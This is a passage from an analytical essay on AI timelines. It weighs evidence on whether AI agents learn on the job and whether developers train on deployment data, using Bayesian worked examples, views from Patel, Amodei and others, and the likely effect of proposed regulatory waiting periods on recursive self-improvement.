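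### Public signs of event B

A trial like this would provide little evidence about event B, which depends on what goes into the next model. Five public signs would be evidence for event B, but each could also appear without it.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A more telling version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies update their models more often | They are releasing lab training and bug fixes in smaller steps | Models improve steadily between major releases, and stop when the company stops collecting data |
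| System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, describe deployment data | The data are for safety tests, or change only the model's tone | The card compares training with and without the data |
| New terms let companies train on more of their customers' work | Lawyers want the rights in case the company needs them later | Large business customers agree to it, perhaps for a discount |
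| The companies with the most users pull ahead | Better models attract users, and users' money pays for computing power | The lead appears in the fields where a company has gained users |
| Customers won't switch to another company's agent | Switching software is always a nuisance | They stay even when they can take all their notes and files with them |

How often developers update a model is the easiest sign to follow but one of the least informative. Cursor updates Composer every few hours, but credited the improvement in Composer 2.5 to changes in lab training.

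The size of a company's lead is more useful if outsiders break it down by field. Suppose two companies' models both score 60 in law and in accounting, and the first company then signs a deal that brings in many accountants as customers. A year later its model scores 70 in law and 80 in accounting, while its rival's scores 70 and 72. The first model gained 10 points more in accounting than in law, and the rival gained 2 points more, so 8 points might come from the accountants' data. General improvements can't explain the difference, because they would have raised the law score too. But the 8 points are an upper estimate, because the company may also have paid experts to write accounting exercises for these customers.

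The benefit of adding users may level off quickly. Lenton and colleagues also trained one shared model on the work of several users, each with different puzzles. The model's saving on new kinds of puzzle rose from 29% with one user to 40% with two, but was 39% with four. This is the only experiment here that bears directly on the returns to pooling, and it fits Patel's doubt that the millionth AI consultant would add much. But four people's puzzles are a poor guide to what a company could learn from a hundred million people's jobs.

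Customers' reluctance to switch is a better sign of event A, because what an agent learns at one firm may never reach the developer. But the sign can mislead even for event A. A firm might keep its agent because another model would make poor use of the agent's notes. In one of Lenton and colleagues' experiments, Qwen got little from notes written by GLM unless both models had expert advice.

### Signs against the forecasts

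Event B is compatible with models whose weights are frozen, because the developer can train on users' sessions between releases. If such models kept improving as fast as before, that would therefore be only weak evidence against event B. Stronger evidence would be a leading company that keeps up with its rivals without training on any deployment data. Even then, the company might be keeping up by learning from the outputs of a rival that does use such data.

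If long-used agents do no better than fresh ones, that would count against event A. The cause could be bad filing, as with GLM's six notes, in which case a software update might change the result. Experienced agents may also do no better because supervisors give them harder work, or because there is little to learn on the job, in which case new employees would not improve either.

The same observation, that experienced and fresh agents look alike, is no evidence against event B, because event B could produce it. If a developer pools what every copy learns and sends it to all of them each week, a fresh agent has the same lessons as one that has been in use for a year.

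Laboratories might also try online updates and abandon them, and what that implies for later years would depend on why they stopped. A company that stopped because its model kept forgetting would have found a technical obstacle, while one that stopped because of privacy law, or because it couldn't test so many versions, would have shown only that the method was too much trouble at the time. Some might just switch from hourly to monthly updates, which would still be deployment learning.

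### How far one sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives event B a 30% chance, then sees a sign that is three times as likely if B will happen as if it won't. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by three gives 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 56%.

Suppose event B happens in 300 of 1,000 possible futures, and the sign appears in 60% of those 300 and 20% of the other 700.

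| | Sign appears | Sign doesn't appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event B happens | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Event B doesn't happen | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| **Chance of event B** | **56%** | **18%** | **30%** |

So a forecaster who looks for the sign and doesn't find it should lower the forecast to 18%. The size of the drop depends on how common the sign is, as well as on the ratio. If the sign appeared in 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, seeing it would still raise the forecast to 56%, but not seeing it would lower the forecast to 6%. A company can keep its use of deployment data secret, so the absence of most public signs should lower the forecast much less than that.

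Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Two independent signs, each three times as likely if event B is true, would raise a 30% probability to 79%. But a company that plans to update its models more often will probably widen its data terms at the same time. If the two signs nearly always occur together, the second adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near the 56% that one sign alone would give.

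### Which signs matter most

The ratios below are rough guesses, and their order is more reliable than their size. "10 for" means the sign is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, and "5 against" means it is five times as likely if the forecast is false.

| Sign | Event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn as well as new employees in a six-month trial with wiped controls | A | 10 for |
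| A system card shows that most of the gain disappears without deployment data | B | 10 for |
| A leading company keeps pace without using any deployment data | B | 5 against |
| A company's lead grows in the fields where it has just gained users | B | 4 for |
| Several laboratories stop training on users' work | B | 4 against |
| Long-used agents do no better than fresh ones | A | 3 against |
| Customers who can take their notes with them still won't switch | A | 2 for |
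| System cards mention deployment data without giving its effect | B | 1.5 for |
| Companies update their models more often | B | 1.3 for |
| Companies widen their data terms | B | 1.2 for |

The first two signs don't get higher ratios because neither settles the question. A trial covers one job, while event A concerns white-collar work in general. The system card comparison removes only one source, and lab training might pass the same test.

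The three signs at the bottom are the easiest for outsiders to check. If all three appeared and were independent, they would raise a 30% forecast to about 50%. They are probably correlated, so the increase should be smaller. The with-and-without comparison on a system card would by itself raise the same forecast to 81%.

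## How much AI timelines depend on this question

Evidence about event A changes a forecast of transformative AI only if such AI depends on learning jobs from experience. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters hold three views on whether it depends on this kind of learning. On the necessity view, AI can't transform the economy until it learns jobs as people do. On the substitution view, on-the-job learning would help, but larger models, broader training and longer contexts can take its place. On the research-first view, AI will automate AI research before it learns most other jobs, and the automated researchers will then solve the problem of learning on the job.

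### The case for each view

Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the June post that contains his 2032 forecast, supports the necessity view with a thought experiment in which AI progress stops immediately. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said that companies would still automate white-collar work within about five years, because collecting data on each task is easy enough. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He argued that companies could automate many separate tasks but couldn't replace an employee with an AI that was unable to build up an understanding of its employer.

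Past disappointments also support the necessity view. Patel wrote in December 2025 that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models had since learned to reason and to pick up patterns from a few examples, yet people kept their jobs. This is a good argument that models lack something, but it doesn't establish that what they lack is learning. Patel himself expected that by 2030 AI would have made significant progress on continual learning but would turn out to lack something else.

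The view has a theoretical basis in the "big world hypothesis" from Sequoia Capital's podcast, which is that no simulator can capture the world. AI also encounters real problems only as they occur, so a laboratory can't always get the experience sooner by buying more computing power.

The substitution view rests mainly on history. Larger models solved many problems in language processing that researchers had once considered fundamental. Patel explained in June 2026 that optimists expect the same to happen with poor learning, and then argued against them.

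In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei answered the objection that models need far more data than people do. He placed a model's original training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts with random weights and a baby's brain doesn't start blank. He placed learning within a context between people's short-term and long-term learning. If he is right, an employee's first six months should be compared with what a model learns from its context, which has been improving quickly. On *EdgeBench*, the amount that models with fixed weights improved in two hours had doubled about every three months.

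Long contexts may still be too expensive for some jobs. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, according to Patel. An AI video editor that watched one hour-long episode a week for six months would need 26 million tokens, even if it saw each episode only once and none of the unused footage. Patel also doubts that practice on simulated tasks would have taught an AI to build SpaceX with $100 million in 2002, or to give better advice than Lyndon Johnson on how to win a Texas Senate race in 1948. He considers it an open question whether spending a trillion dollars on practice environments, instead of billions, would be enough.

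Patel adopted the research-first view this year. In December 2025, he had compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and makes it up in volume. By November, he was citing figures from inside the laboratories. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use AI, not what they discover with it.

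Patel also thinks that AI research needs less originality than people suppose. He cites Sholto Douglas's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, Patel also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic data, which require no expertise outside AI. Automated researchers might therefore improve general models a great deal through work inside the laboratory alone, which would bring transformative AI closer but make event B less likely.

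Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, took part in a September discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion, he said that further progress might require new methods that existing AI can't invent. If on-the-job learning is one of those methods, the automated researchers expected to invent it would be unable to.

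The research-first view is compatible with the necessity view. Learning from deployment could be necessary for transformative AI but have little effect on when it arrives, if automated researchers would solve the problem within months.

### What 2026 showed

In 2026, AI systems finished software tasks that take a skilled programmer a day, and proved major open conjectures. As Patel recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem a little over a year later.

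The model that solved the Millennium Prize problem probably had fixed weights during its 88 hours of work, as most deployed models do, though a laboratory could update an unreleased model's weights while it works. If the weights were fixed, the model made all its progress using what it could hold in its context or write down. This is good evidence for the substitution view, at least for problems that take days and have answers a program can check.

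A model's success in proving theorems is much weaker evidence about jobs with slow, unclear feedback, such as a trial lawyer's. The necessity view is compatible with this success, because a model can practise mathematics on problems with checkable answers. A model would be about as likely to prove the theorems whether or not a lawyer's job requires learning from experience, so the proofs should hardly change a forecaster's view of that job.

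AI's results on open-ended work are less impressive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This weakens the case for the earliest research-first dates, but it doesn't show what the agents lacked. They may have needed better judgement more than better learning. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in the September discussion that poor judgement still limits models in research and engineering.

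Patel's video editor example is just as hard to interpret. GPT-6's failure at the job fits the necessity view, but models have also been trained on much less good data for video and computer use than for text. More laboratory training might fix that.

Amodei told Patel in February that models had already begun to carry over skills from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He still had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. After 2026, a forecaster could reasonably lower their estimate of the chance that automating AI research requires on-the-job learning, but the evidence gives much less reason to do so for the work of lawyers, managers or salespeople.

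### A worked example

Suppose that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if someone solves the learning problem or the problem turns out not to matter, and no chance otherwise. Let *r* be the chance that on-the-job learning is necessary and *s* the chance that someone solves it in time. The total chance is:

> P = 0.6 × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *s*]

Here 1 − *r* is the probability that learning isn't necessary, and *r* × *s* is the probability that it is necessary and someone solves it. If *r* is 50% and *s* is 30%, the timeline forecast is 0.6 × 0.65, or 39%. Raising *s* to 70% makes it 0.6 × 0.85, or 51%. A forecaster who becomes 40 percentage points more confident of a solution should therefore raise the timeline forecast by only 12 points.

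| Chance that learning is necessary | Total if *s* is 30% | Total if *s* is 70% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 25% | 49.5% | 55.5% | 6 points |
| 50% | 39% | 51% | 12 points |
| 75% | 28.5% | 46.5% | 18 points |
| 100% | 18% | 42% | 24 points |

If learning is certain to be necessary, the same news about a solution raises the total from 18% to 42%, twice as large a change.

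Finding out whether learning is necessary can be more useful than finding out when it will arrive. If *s* stays at 30%, lowering *r* from 50% to 25% raises the total from 39% to 49.5%. With *r* at 50%, the same increase would require raising *s* from 30% to 65%.

It is extreme to assume that transformative AI has no chance in futures where learning is necessary but unsolved. AI might transform the economy through science and software alone, even if it never learned to be a good office manager. If the chance in those futures is 20% instead, the totals become 46% and 54%, and the difference shrinks from 12 points to 8.

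The formula also treats progress on learning as unrelated to progress on everything else. On the research-first view, both depend on whether AI automates research. Here is a second invented example, in which learning is certainly necessary:

| | AI automates research by 2030 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that someone solves the learning problem | 80% | 20% |
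| Chance of transformative AI if someone does | 90% | 30% |
| **Chance of transformative AI** | **72%** | **6%** |

The average is 39%. Multiplying the average chance of a solution (50%) by the average chance of transformative AI given a solution (60%) gives 30%, which is too low because the two kinds of progress tend to happen together. In this example, finding out whether AI will automate research would change the forecast far more than most news about learning methods.

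### Pooled learning and fast growth

Patel expects on-the-job learning to cause very fast growth even without automated research, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of a model could combine everything they learn, whereas an accountant can't hand 20 years of experience to a colleague. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and Patel thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even without better algorithms.

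Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested to Patel that specialised agents could do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. Much of the computing power for the agents' work is already used to serve users. According to Patel, this takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power and at present does little to improve the model.

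Pooling would broaden a model's knowledge. A million copies working office hours would gain a million years of work experience every year. Whether the model would keep improving quickly depends on how much each extra copy adds. Patel suspects the returns follow a power law, in which each doubling of the number of copies brings the same proportional improvement.

Suppose each doubling of the number of copies cuts the model's errors by 10%. Going from one copy to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, which would reduce 100 errors to about 35. Going from 1,000 copies to a million takes about ten more and would leave about 12. The first 999 extra copies would therefore prevent about 65 errors, and the next 999,000 would prevent only about 23.

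Continued growth would then require companies to deploy many more copies each year. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. If the number of copies at work grew that fast, errors would fall by about 30% a year, which would be rapid but hardly explosive progress. Amodei acknowledged that the economy is too small for such growth to last.

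More efficient learning could matter more than pooling. In his comment on the June post, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, using the same amount of computation, could fit about 3,300 lifetimes of learning into one such run. If each lifetime took 1,000 times as much computation, the run would cover only about three.

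Patel doesn't expect one company to take all the gains. He thinks the first version of continual learning will work poorly, and that rivals will see how it works and copy it. Earlier advantages that were supposed to reinforce themselves, such as having more chat users, haven't kept competitors from catching up. Copying would limit the leader's advantage, but it could make the whole field advance faster.

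### Data rights, narrow skills and slow organisations

Customers might not let developers pool what the copies learn. In the power-law example, losing half the copies would undo only one doubling, so errors would be about 11% higher. But this assumes that the customers who refuse do the same kinds of work as those who agree. If every hospital refused, the model would learn very little about running a ward from a million copies in other workplaces.

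Even if customers agreed, much of what the copies learned would be useful only where they learned it. Patel's example is how the parts of an organisation fit together, which he says developers can't put into a shared training run. He also points out that Cursor Tab's users all train it to do the same thing, and he hasn't seen a model learn different things for different users in this way.

Narrow updates can also damage general skills. According to 张, O'Neill said in the September discussion that hundreds of small updates for one firm lead to catastrophic forgetting, whether the developer uses imitation or on-policy distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation is a form of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves old skills better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that a model eventually stops improving if its developer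 keeps training it from the same base, which is why companies start again with new bases.

All three participants expected the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour, and thought this would solve continual learning. Such frequent releases might produce event B, but not necessarily event A.

Organisations may also be slow to give AI the work it could learn from. Amodei told Patel that big companies adopt Claude Code many months later than start-ups do, even though a programmer can set it up immediately. Their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to make it available to all the staff.

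Patel had dismissed this kind of explanation as "cope" in December 2025. He argued that an AI worker could read a firm's entire Slack history in minutes, and that a firm that liked one copy could hire more copies without risking a bad hire. Since firms hire people all the time, he concluded that slow adoption mainly showed that the models weren't good enough. His argument is persuasive for firms that could use another employee, but less so where the delay comes from outside the firm, as in drug development. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds a promising drug.

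Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Two of them had already argued that AI is "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the obstacles to faster change as permanent. For drugs, they want to know what prevents researchers from doing more testing in computer simulations.

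Slow adoption by organisations would affect the three views differently. If AI has to learn from deployment, slow adoption holds back its capabilities as well as its effects, because a model can't learn from jobs nobody has given it. If automated research comes first, capabilities can grow quickly inside the laboratory, and slow adoption delays only the effects.

### Whether rules could delay it

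Governments could also slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve the next generation of AI. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models.

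*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much such waits, including the 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try as an experiment, would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

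These are medians from wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has separately delayed a training run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Lifland's model, a six-week delay of this kind, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

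Delays this short would hardly affect a forecast for 2032. If the chance of transformative AI were rising by 10 points a year just before the deadline, a five-month delay would lower it by about 4 points. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown because he thinks making the risks very small will take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. A slowdown of many years could affect timelines more than whether models learn on the job.

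Deployment learning would be awkward to regulate under Amodei's proposals. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. If a company updated its model every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, regulators would have to decide which updates counted as a new model.

The waiting period has a similar gap. If customers' sessions with one model help train the next, the company is arguably using the first model to improve the second. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then allow only four to six generations a year, compared with the 52 weekly updates in Patel's scenario for 2027. But a single weekly update might be too small to count as "significantly" more capable, so the wait might never apply. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that had completed the wait.

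Liability could also make companies cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. When an AI has spent six months learning from one customer, a court may struggle to decide how much the developer and the customer each contributed to a harmful habit. Some developers might leave on-the-job learning switched off until courts settle this.

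A direct ban on continual learning, which Amodei raised in February as a possible safety measure, could have a much larger effect. A ban that stopped all on-the-job learning would lower the total in the first worked example from 39% to 30% if such learning has a 50% chance of being necessary, and from 18% to zero if it is certain to be necessary. But if longer contexts can do the same job and the ban permits them, the ban would hardly delay transformative AI.
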